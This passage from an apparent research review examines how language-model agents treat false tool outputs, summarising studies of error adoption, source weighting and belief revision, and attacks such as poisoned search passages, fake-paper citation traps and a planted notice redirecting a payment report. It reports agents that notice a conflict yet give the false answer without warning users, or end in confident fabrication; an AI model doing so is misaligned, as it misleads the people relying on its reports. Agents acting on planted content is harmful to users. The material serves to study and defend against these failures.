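Some language models' choices depend on whether reports share an origin. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagreed. In one comparison, two speakers relayed either the same original observation or two separate ones. Having separate observations changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 59, while repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's by only 2. Repetition had more influence in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which found that repeating a claim could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source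 and that prompting did not sufficiently correct this.

### Test 1: change the return

The most direct test keeps the agent, task and briefing the same but replaces a true tool output with a false one. *Don't Blindly Trust It* compares accurate evidence, misleading evidence and no evidence. With no evidence, the agent has to fall back on its own knowledge. If it does worse with misleading evidence than with none, the tool has done net harm. If the same false belief appears in all three conditions, the tool output did not cause it.

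This test measures how much the agent's answer depends on the input, but a high adoption rate does not prove that the agent evaluates badly. In the worked example where the tool has a 95% chance of working, an agent that always accepted the tool's answer would be right 95.6% of the time, compared with 90% for one that ignored it. Accepting every answer is therefore the best policy, but an experimenter who corrupted every answer would see this agent adopt all of them.

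The override rate counts only questions that the model answers correctly without a tool, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The agent in the example also starts out favouring the right answer, and it should still change its mind. Yang and colleagues require only two correct answers in three attempts without the tool, so the model may still be quite unsure. A better sign of bad evaluation is an agent that reports B as certain when the evidence supports only 71% confidence.

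The two runs are also hard to compare because the agent may react to a strange return by searching again, so they soon differ in more than one return. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that use tools to examine images, partly avoids this problem by asking for the model's best answer immediately before and after a call. In 309 cases, the model's answer was right before the tool gave a wrong output, and the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). Some of the right answers may have been guesses, and another model judged which outputs were wrong.

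The false return may also differ from the true one in more than accuracy. *Don't Blindly Trust It* uses two kinds of misleading passages, some taken from unrelated questions and others on the right topic but with the wrong content. An agent that rejects only the unrelated passages may be good at recognizing irrelevant text but still often miss false information.

### Test 2: change the source or the context

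An experimenter can also keep the false content the same and change where it appears to come from. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same wrong calculation results in three ways. The models adopted 40.2% of them when a code-running tool returned them, 1.8% when the user supplied them, and 3.8% when they appeared under a heading for background text. The content alone can't explain this gap. The models adopted false search results at similar rates in all three cases (75.4%, 77.4% and 82.7%).

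Yang and colleagues warn that these conditions also differed in which tools the models could use and how the exchange was structured. A difference between sources isn't necessarily a mistake, because a program is usually better at arithmetic than the person using it.

A result is easier to judge when the experimenter changes something that clearly should matter. In another part of their study, Zhang and colleagues had two sources disagree. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. At face value, these records give the better source's report a likelihood ratio of 7 and the other's a ratio of 1, so a reasoner with no other evidence should change which source it believes after the swap. Zhang and colleagues do not score either choice as correct, but they also asked each model, in a separate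 context, which source had the better record.

| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

These models had the same information and could all identify the better source, but some hardly used that knowledge. This is a failure of evaluation, so better input would not fix it.

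Bad evaluation may be a failure to use an ability rather than a lack of one. Theorists of delusion also disagree about this distinction. Qwen3.5-27B changed by only 1.0 points after the swap under the original prompt. The change rose to 25.6 points when the prompt restated the relevant facts, and to 64.4 when it organised those facts and added a general rule for weighing evidence. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, changed by less than one point with all three prompts.

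Adding any text to a prompt can change a model's behaviour, so this test needs a control. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant material of similar length, the influence of presentation order on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 41.8 points to 16.0. A forced choice also hides changes in confidence, because a model that went from 60% to 90% sure of A would choose A both times.

The agent's prompt is also part of its context, and it can affect how much the agent trusts a false tool result. In *ToolGate*, a tool falsely claimed that an object in an image was absent, and the agent's belief that the object was there fell to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt told the agent to be sceptical, that belief fell only to 0.46. When the tool was right, belief stayed at about 0.99 under both prompts, so the sceptical prompt did not make the agent doubt correct results.

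### Test 3: supply contrary evidence later

In the remaining test, the agent forms the false belief and then receives a true report. If a second, independent tool of the same quality reports A in the worked example, its report has a likelihood ratio for B of 1/21.7, which cancels the first report and returns belief in B to 0.10.

An agent can fail this test because of an earlier mistake. If it has seen three reports of B from a tool that may be stuck, the contrary report should lower its belief in B from 0.80 to about 0.16. If it wrongly treated the three reports as independent, its belief will still be 0.98 after it gives the new report the right weight. It will seem to be refusing to revise its belief, when its mistake was counting the same evidence three times. The experimenter therefore needs to know how sure the agent was before the new evidence arrived.

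*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models revise conclusions drawn from general rules that have exceptions. For example, a person who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, and should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The test uses made-up words so that models cannot rely on what they know from training. After each new fact, the model must say whether the conclusion still holds. In default reasoning, one of the three types of task, it must also say whether the fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion.

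On the default reasoning tasks, when a new fact defeated a conclusion GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model dropped the conclusion only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of such facts as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer for only 20.3%. Qwen3-32B was 67 points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones, and extended reasoning reduced this gap to less than one point. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, so reasoning does not always prevent the problem.

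The order of the questions also matters. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact first, the share of defeating facts that Gemma-4-31B labelled correctly fell from 97% to 26%. So the apparent gap between what a model recognises and what it concludes depends partly on how the experimenter asks.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes "belief inertia", in which agents acting in simulated physical environments stick to prior beliefs despite explicit observations. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), which simulates a team of medical specialists, early notes in a patient's record continued to shape the agents' reasoning after later evidence contradicted them. Hiding the early notes reduced the effect. This suggests that a belief can also persist because a false tool result usually stays in the context and the agent reads it again at every step, much as the missing response in Capgras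 recurs.

By contrast, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models searching for the best experimental conditions overreacted to new data instead of clinging to their earlier beliefs. The study relied on the martingale property of rational belief, which means that an agent's current belief should equal the average of its possible next beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. In the worked example, the tool has about a 14% chance of reporting B, which would raise belief in B to 0.71, and an 86% chance of reporting A, which would lower it to 0.005. The weighted average is 0.10, the agent's original belief.

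*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same property to detect entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favour of what one already believes. The method doesn't require calculating how much each piece of evidence should count. But it measures a pattern across many cases, so it can't show whether one particular belief is entrenched.

These findings are compatible because the tasks differ, and a model can be rigid in one and credulous in another. An experimenter should therefore follow up with both true corrections and further falsehoods, to see whether the agent can tell them apart.

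### Earlier uses of "delusion" in AI

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) uses the word "delusion" for a mistake that arises when a model trained to predict an expert's behaviour begins to act for itself. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there.

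Now the model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It predicts that the expert would be equally likely to open either box, so it picks box 1 at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize.

P(prize in box 1 | the expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(the model opens box 1)) = 1/2

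The "do" marks an action that the model chose itself. Such an action can affect what happens next, but it is not evidence of where the prize already was. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent should learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model mistakes its own play for the expert's, it multiplies the odds that the machine it played is the best, relative to any other machine, by 6. A loss should then divide those odds by 3, so a losing play still doubles them. In one run of twenty plays, this model never tried the best machine and played the same wrong one nineteen times, although only five of the twenty plays paid out. When the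 model treated its plays as its own choices, it ended up favouring the best machine in all three runs.

The repair agent could likewise guess that the database is down, write this in its reasoning, and later read the sentence as an established fact. The tools may have returned nothing false, so this is bad evaluation of sound input. Ortega and colleagues mention that the human brain avoids a similar mistake by sending a copy of each movement command to the senses, so that people don't mistake their own movements for outside events.

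The mistake can occur only when the expert knew a fact that the model lacks. Ortega and colleagues expect the mistake to matter little when observations reveal that fact clearly, as a detailed and accurate log might. They also note that standard reinforcement learning avoids the mistake by treating actions as choices made outside the model.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related effect in long tasks, where models make more errors once their context contains their own past errors. Asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem, but removing older turns from the context helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the earlier findings, larger models were no less prone to the effect, but extended reasoning removed it. A possible explanation, based on Ortega's argument, is that a model treats its past errors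 as evidence that it is continuing the work of someone who makes errors.

Planning researchers use "delusion" in a sense closer to the two-factor account. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a series of studies in which planning systems pursue imagined goals they cannot reach. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024), one component proposes target states and a separate evaluator learns to reject the impossible ones. Researchers can improve that evaluator without changing the other component. In a language model, the same network generates and evaluates ideas, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour which function failed.

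Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, use "delusion" differently, to mean a wrong answer in which the model's confidence exceeds its average confidence in its correct answers. They tested open models on general-knowledge questions and found that the models were more likely to keep delusions than other wrong answers when asked to reconsider, and less likely to replace them with "I don't know" after being trained to give that reply.

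However, an error that meets this definition does not show that the model evaluates evidence badly. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 10% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and some of those errors will exceed the threshold. The share of errors that count as delusions also depends heavily on how one measures confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, it ranged from 20% to 69%.

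The input may also be the cause, if training data count as input. In an experiment with questions about fictional entities, Xu and colleagues found that the training data contained, on average, 27 similar questions with the same answer for each delusion. Removing the most similar questions cut the rate of delusions by 79%.

The models also made fewer of these confident errors when they received 20 relevant passages with each question. The rate of delusions fell by 65 to 72%, about as much as the rate of other errors. People with clinical delusions typically resist such evidence. But the models received the passages before they answered, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have changed an answer they had already given.

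### Where the analogy breaks down

Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett require a factor to be abnormal. An agent's trust in its tools isn't abnormal, because developers train agents to trust tool results. Tools give an agent information it lacks, and an agent that doubted every result would be of little use.

Training can increase this trust even when developers reward accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained three models with rewards for correct answers, using both true and false search results. The rate of adopting false results rose from 68.8% to 71.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 67.2% to 68.1% in Gemma-4-31B, but fell in Qwen3-30B. These changes are small, but they suggest that excessive trust can be learned, rather than caused by damage to an ability the model once had. There is also no obvious healthy group to compare agents with, because the models in Zhang and colleagues' study used the same evidence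 so differently. A failure of evaluation in an agent therefore has to be defined as falling short of a standard such as Bayes' rule.

That standard also has to allow for a sound reasoner who is deceived. A capable attacker can give an agent a false return that shows no sign of being wrong, and believing it is no more irrational than believing a good forgery. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for dishonest behaviour in agents, similarly does not treat reliance on a corrupted response as sufficient evidence of deception if the agent could not have known that the response was corrupted. In one of its cases, a user asks for a monthly Amazon Prime subscription. The response calls the membership monthly, but a warning mentions a yearly charge of $140 and the account history confirms it. An agent that reports success without mentioning the charge has ignored evidence it had.

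Bad input and bad evaluation are harder to tell apart when an agent could have found contrary evidence but never looked. Patients hear their families' objections whether they want to or not, while an agent chooses most of what it sees by deciding which tools to call. Poor evaluation can therefore lead to poor input, as when the repair agent blames the database and never checks the certificate. Corlett's objection that beliefs may alter perception applies even more clearly here. An experimenter who supplies all the evidence will miss this kind of failure.

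The clinical word can also suggest more than the evidence supports. *Martingale Score* uses "belief" loosely, for the confidence a model expresses in its output. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) argues for setting testable criteria before attributing psychopathology to a model. It uses a theory in which symptoms cause one another, as guilt might cause low mood, partly because some rival theories depend on subjective experience or a biological body. The two-factor explanation of Capgras begins with a bodily response, so the analogy to agents covers only the division between input and evaluation, not the experience or the illness.

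A patient can keep a delusion for years, whereas an agent's false belief may disappear when the run ends, unless the agent has saved it in a file or summary that a later run reads. "False belief" is usually the more accurate term. "Delusion" fits better when the agent had good reason to doubt the tool's output at the time and kept believing it after seeing enough evidence to change a sound reasoner's mind.

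## How often do agents accept false tool returns, and do they notice?

In a study published in September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested how 14 models responded when three tools returned plausible errors. On average, the agents repeated the error to the user in 68.0% of web search tasks, 40.1% of document summaries and 35.5% of calculations. They often did so even when they could have answered correctly without the tool, and some had already written the correct answer in their reasoning. Accepting the error was not always poor judgment, because an agent usually has good reason to trust a search engine or a program more than its own memory.

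### Earlier research on conflicting information

Before agents were common, researchers studied how models respond when a passage in the prompt contradicts what they learned in training. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes a method, proposed by Longpre and others in 2021, of replacing the answer to a question in a document with a different name. Models didn't consistently favour either the passage or their own knowledge. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) cites several studies in which models tended to follow the passage, and notes that its relevance, its length and the amount of evidence affected this. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse when a task required them to contradict what they knew. When a task called only for their own knowledge, an implausible passage misled them less than a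 plausible one.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. Accuracy dropped by as much as 47% compared with the models working on their own, and the models often made up a justification for the wrong number. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were mostly not misled when the calculator only reversed the sign. The experiment put the false number in the prompt, whereas an agent decides when to call a tool and can investigate a surprising result.

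### How the researchers falsified the tools

For web search, Yang and colleagues used 418 factual questions with answers that never change, change slowly or change quickly. The agent wrote its own queries, and for each one it received up to five real search results that another model had rewritten to support a false answer.

Each question had three possible false answers. For the question about Germany's chancellor, these were a plausible one (Olaf Scholz), an unrelated one ("11") and an invented one ("Teslan Fengrave"). The rewriting also removed the correct answer from the results, so the agent could not find it by searching again.

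In the second task, the agent had to summarise well-known research papers, nineteenth-century novels, and papers that appeared after the models' training had ended. It could not read the documents, but it could ask a sub-agent, a second agent working for it, for a five-sentence summary of each. In the plausible condition, the researchers replaced one of the summary's main claims with a false one, such as that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on convolution instead of attention. In another condition, they kept all the true claims and added a false one.

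The third tool ran Python code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers changed every number that the code printed:

false number = ± (true number × r) or ± (true number ÷ r)

For plausible errors, r was between 1.01 and 2, and it was about 1.1 or less in half of them. For large errors, r was between about 2 and 101. Half of the false numbers also had the wrong sign. For example, the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 is 7.047. If r is 1.2, the agent would see that number multiplied or divided by 1.2 (8.456 or 5.872), possibly with a minus sign.

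A program graded the arithmetic, and a language model judged whether the other final answers had adopted the falsehood. The judge agreed with human graders on 98.5% of sampled search answers and 94.4% of sampled summaries. Answers that combined the true and false versions didn't count as adoption.

### How often agents adopted the errors

The override rate in this table covers plausible errors on questions the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

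| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption of plausible errors | Override rate | Adoption of other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated answer), 36.9% (invented answer) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (large error) |

The agents' acceptance of a tool's answer depended on its content. In search, they were more than five times as likely to adopt a plausible answer as an unrelated one, but they still adopted unrelated answers in about one case in eight. Some of these may have been the right kind of answer by chance, such as a year for a question about a year, and therefore less absurd than "11" for a chancellor's name.

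Agents adopted fewer errors on material they were likely to know. They accepted 24.0% of the plausible errors about well-known papers and 55.4% of those about papers published after their training. With the code executor, they accepted 13.0% of wrong sums and 57.1% of wrong logarithms. Knowing the answer protected them less in search. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey that had reached space earlier but not orbit.

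Models with similar skill at a task could differ widely in how much they deferred to the tool. Muse-Glimmer-30B and GPT-5.4-nano both solved about 93% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but Muse adopted 4.9% of the plausible errors and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. Extended reasoning helped some models. For example, it lowered Qwen3-235B's override rate from 66.4% to 44.1% in search and from 34.0% to 17.0% in arithmetic, but made little difference in the summaries.

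Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test on four frontier models, using 90 of the questions.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models resisted better than the average of the original 14, but still adopted about half of the errors. The override rates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.6% to 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered each question only once without searching, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

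### The same number from a tool and from a user

Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the false calculations from the code executor but only 1.8% of those from the user. The gap was about as wide on problems the models could solve unaided, at 39.4% against 0.2%. GPT-5.4-mini adopted nearly half of the tool's errors and none of the user's. The models were evidently able to reject the false numbers, since they usually did when the user provided them.

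The models' instructions may have contributed to this gap. Yang and colleagues told models with the code executor to "Use the tool to solve the problem" and told models without a tool to "Solve the problem yourself". If the models that received the user's number were also told to solve the problem themselves, they may have ignored the number because they were following that instruction.

The results of the search experiment fit this explanation. The researchers told the models that a search tool was available but did not tell them to use it, and the models adopted false information about equally often from the tool and from the user, though Gemma-4-31B adopted 83.7% of the false search results that the user supplied and 66.0% of those it found itself. Another possible explanation is that a model can check a calculation without a tool more easily than a recent fact, so it would be more likely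 to reject a user's wrong number than a user's wrong news. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Earlier studies, which put conflicting passages directly in the prompt, are a poor guide to how agents treat tools. Testing these models only with numbers in the prompt would have suggested that they almost never accept false calculations.

### Do the agents notice?

Agents tended to make more tool calls when the tool's output was false. Nearly every model did so with the code executor, which suggests that they found the numbers suspicious. For more direct evidence, Yang and colleagues had another model read the reasoning just before the final answer in runs where an agent adopted a plausible error. They had the full reasoning for only two models, both Qwen.

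| Model and tool | Reasoning mentioned a conflict | Reasoning mentioned the correct answer | Final answer warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, code executor | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code executor | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

These figures somewhat overstate how often the models recognised the error, because a remark about rounding or formatting could count as a conflict, and a model could mention the correct answer without endorsing it. For two GPT models, the reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in only 4.1 to 14.6% of such runs. OpenAI doesn't provide the full reasoning, so the summaries may leave out some doubts.

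Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted an error from search or the code executor included a warning about it. Two-thirds of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in about half of the search answers where it adopted an error. Without that model, the rate falls to 1.5%.

Agents notice a fault much more often when the tool reports an error than when it returns a plausible wrong value. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on simulated tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. Each run contained at most one fault. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs in which the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% may not have been reactions to the fault.

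Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults less often than non-reasoning models from the same family, by 9.3 percentage points on average. This seems to conflict with the Qwen results, in which extended reasoning usually reduced adoption of plausible errors. But Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote about it after the call, so the count could have missed faults that a reasoning model considered only in its private reasoning.

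Some agents never notice that a tool's output is false. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6 to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication. It traces these fabrications to agents accepting the bad data when they first saw it, before retrying anything.

An agent may also doubt a number but report it because it thinks it has to give one. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalogue met certain conditions. In some runs the catalogue ignored one of the conditions and returned a believable but wrong count. Seven openly available models gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of these runs. When a separate check detected the fault and warned the agent, the figure was still 70.1%.

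After a warning, the agents' stated confidence averaged 0.43, compared with 1.00 when the catalogue worked properly, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When Dip and colleagues also told the agents they could answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to 18.2%. Giving this permission without a warning made almost no difference. Many agents had therefore noticed the warning but assumed they should still report a count.

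The same may be true of the agents that Yang and colleagues tested, because their prompts required a final answer in a fixed format and did not mention that they could leave a question open. The adoption rate measures what an agent tells the user, so it may be higher than the rate of false belief.

### When is it reasonable to trust the tool?

Even an agent that can usually solve a problem by itself may be right to accept a different answer from a tool. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the arithmetic problems unaided. Suppose that Python returns the correct result 99.9% of the time and that the two make mistakes independently. If they disagree, and one of them is right, the probabilities are:

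Python right and the model wrong = 0.999 × 0.069 ≈ 0.0689

Python wrong and the model right = 0.001 × 0.931 ≈ 0.00093

The odds are about 74 to 1 in Python's favour. Based on these averages alone, a model should give up its own answer, so GPT-5.4-mini's override rate of 49.1% doesn't prove that it evaluates evidence badly. If the model had checked its work and had 99.9% confidence in this particular result, the odds would be even.

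Trusting the tool is often more reasonable in search. Facts can change; a former chancellor, for example, can return to office. The models also knew only about half of the answers, and every relevant search result supported the same falsehood. An agent has less excuse for changing its mind about a historical fact, such as one about Laika, but even there several apparently separate sources contradicted its memory.

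In an additional test, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that only a sub-agent had read. They adopted 94.7% of the false claims in its reports, the highest rate in the study. This rate is among the easiest to defend, because the reports were the agents' only account of the documents, and agents that received accurate reports answered 99.2% of the questions correctly. The override rate of 91.9% is also less alarming than it looks, because some of the answers the agents supposedly knew were probably guesses. With four options per question, an agent guessing at random would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of the questions.

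But tools are not always so reliable. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, compared models' answers with and without tools on standard tests. When GPT-4o's two answers differed, the answer with tools was right more often (on 7.2% of all questions, against 2.7% for the answer from memory). For QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, the answer from memory was right far more often (33.4% against 5.6%). Cheng and colleagues note that a model can choose an unsuitable tool, give it the wrong input or misread its output. An agent should therefore consider how well a tool has worked for it, not just how well the tool works in general.

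Some agents don't look for that information even when they can get it. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, asked small Qwen2.5 models to sort research papers by subject with the help of a trained predictor. Nobody had tampered with the predictor, but it was right only 30 to 71% of the time, depending on the type of paper. The largest model gave the same answer as the predictor at least 97.6% of the time. It could also have requested a score meant to flag likely mistakes, but in 83% of cases it made only one call, for the prediction. The model did worse on its own, so following the predictor made sense, but it should have checked when the predictor was likely to be wrong.

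### Errors that the agents should have caught

An agent can recognize an impossible output without knowing how reliable the tool is. For example, a positive number raised to a power can't be negative. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted 78.0% of the plausible errors on such problems, although only about half of those errors kept the right sign. It apparently reported an impossible negative result in roughly a quarter of these runs.

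Most agents were better at spotting an error when it reversed the sign of the answer. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted 56.3% of plausible arithmetic errors that kept the sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. Gemma-4-31B never adopted a reversed sign in these runs, but it accepted nearly all the false results for powers that kept the correct sign. It seems to have rejected obvious errors and otherwise accepted the program's output.

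People also accept false results from tools. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave university students a calculator that showed wrong answers to some problems. Students counted as suspicious if they repeated a calculation or entered the correct answer instead. When the calculator added 15%, so that a woman born in 1942 was 60 in 1994 instead of 52, 21% of the students who used it on that problem became suspicious. On a harder division problem, only 7% did. In a second experiment the calculator added 120%, and the figures rose to 61% and 15%. When it gave a negative answer to −9 × −7, 58% were suspicious. The chance to win a gift card improved students' scores overall but did not make them more suspicious. People with no disorder of reasoning therefore often trust a calculator uncritically, though doing so is still poor evaluation.

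An agent with the code executor could also have easily discovered the fault by asking the program to print 1. The researchers changed every number the program printed, so it would have returned a different number, such as 1.2 if r was 1.2, and the agent would have known not to trust the program. Running the original calculation again was much less useful because it gave the same wrong answer.

The strongest evidence of bad handling comes from the Qwen runs with the code executor. In most runs where these models adopted an error, they had mentioned a conflict, the correct answer, or both before giving the false number. They may still have judged that Python was more likely to be right, but they should have warned the user about the disagreement. Qwen3-30B did not do so in any of its 355 such runs.

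## What changes when someone falsifies the returns on purpose?

Unlike a broken tool, an attacker can choose falsehoods that the agent will probably believe and make them agree with one another. In the repair task, a faulty logger might record a firewall fault while the monitoring tool still shows the firewall working normally. An intruder could alter both, and perhaps every other source the agent would check.

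How far an agent can defend itself depends on what the attacker can reach. In *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of agents that solve security puzzles, the attacker plants deceptions in the material the agent inspects but can't touch the model, its instructions or its tools. The agent can reject each deception by testing it against direct evidence. A more powerful attacker sits between the agent and its tools and rewrites what they return. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study this attacker, who also can't change the model or its instructions. They assume that the agent can't independently check what its tools return. They consider the attack easiest where agents get tools from third parties or search collections that any user can add to, and harder where an agent works in a closed environment with a fixed set of tools.

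### A few false sources among many honest ones

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested agents that had plenty of honest evidence. They generated four artificial webs with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so models could not know the answers from training. Agents answered 587 questions by searching and reading. In one condition, the researchers placed a false article at the top of the first search results. The true claims appeared in several independent articles, while the false ones typically appeared only in the planted article.

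| Model | Correct answers without the false article | Correct answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents searched only slightly more when the false article was present. GPT-5 made an average of 6.61 tool calls with it and 6.45 without it, although the limit was 100 rounds of calls. The models' stated confidence also stayed high. People who used the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it, though only on a small sample from one of the webs.

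It is usually sensible to give the top search result some extra weight, but not to prefer it to several independent articles that contradict it. These failures were therefore mostly due to poor evaluation. All the models came from OpenAI, and the newest was from 2025, so current models may do better.

Zhan and colleagues also found that a little false content had a large effect. Their agents judged whether claims from a fact-checking dataset were true, using ten passages from a search tool. With no poisoned passages, the agents gave the wrong verdict 7.9% of the time. This rose to 40.2% with one poisoned passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. Declining to give a verdict did not count as wrong.

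Poisoned passages written in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most often, 54.8% of the time. Formal passages full of citations misled them 42.4% of the time, and vague rumours 36.9%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made models wary of text written openly to persuade, but not of plain statements.

They also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") as when it was confident ("results prove"), at 14.5% versus 6.8%. If so, an attacker could make agents more likely to reject a true claim by hedging it. But these rates appear to represent only about ten errors versus five, and only two of the five agents showed the difference.

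### Traps that waste an agent's time

An attacker can also stall an agent by sending it after worthless leads. Zhan and colleagues added fake papers to an index of 9,878 real ones and asked agents to write literature reviews with a budget of ten tool calls. A fake survey cited other fake papers, whose references eventually led back to the survey. Ordinary faults can also send agents round in loops, but here someone designed the loop to look like productive research.

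The two experiments together took more than 11,000 runs on five agents. Zhan and colleagues later repeated the main tests on five newer ones.

| Agent | Wrong verdicts with half the passages poisoned | Runs in which the agent opened a fake paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
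| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (newer) | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (newer) | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (newer) | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (newer) | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (newer) | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Llama's low figure in the last column is misleading, because it both opened a paper and followed its references in only 8 of 450 runs, and it fell into the trap in 7 of those. The share of lookups an agent makes on fake papers after entering the trap is better evidence of a problem than opening one, since an agent may have to open a paper to find out whether it is any good. Once in the trap, the other four older agents made between 45% and 73% of their lookups on fake papers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 made less than 20%.

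Agents rarely fell into the infinite loops that the paper's abstract describes. They returned to fake papers two or more times in only 0.9% of runs. More often, they trusted a fake paper without looping, or looped once and ran out of calls.

Zhan and colleagues argue that these traps work whatever the agent believes. In several of their examples, though, the agent did form a false belief. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 listed a fake survey among the key papers on their topic. DeepSeek-V3 expressed only medium confidence but kept following the fake references. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, often noticed that a famous paper was missing from the results and relied on its prior knowledge. An attacker who fabricates papers therefore also has to consider what the agent expects to find in the results.

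Zhan and colleagues tested whether the two weaknesses are related by training a classifier to predict when one attack would succeed, then applying it to the other. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that resisting false content and avoiding traps are separate abilities. In the abstract, they go further and claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other.

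The agents' results don't support that stronger claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted false content best, and it was also the least likely to enter a trap when it used the citation tools properly (50.9% of such runs, compared with 87.5% to 99.0% for the others). Among the newer agents, the two that resisted false content best also entered the fewest traps. Five agents in each group are too few to show that the two abilities are correlated. But a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good one on the other, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of wrong verdicts in the table and still entered more than half of the traps.

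### Acting without an available check

Agents often act on a planted claim even when they could easily check it. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, call this an evidence-grounding defect. The agent treats a claim from its environment as sufficient reason to act, doesn't check it against current evidence it could obtain, and does the wrong thing as a result. The term also covers claims that are out of date or come from a source with no authority on the matter.

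In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to a particular address. The agent comes across a notice saying this address is obsolete and giving a new one. The original address still works, but the agent believes the notice and sends the report to the wrong place.

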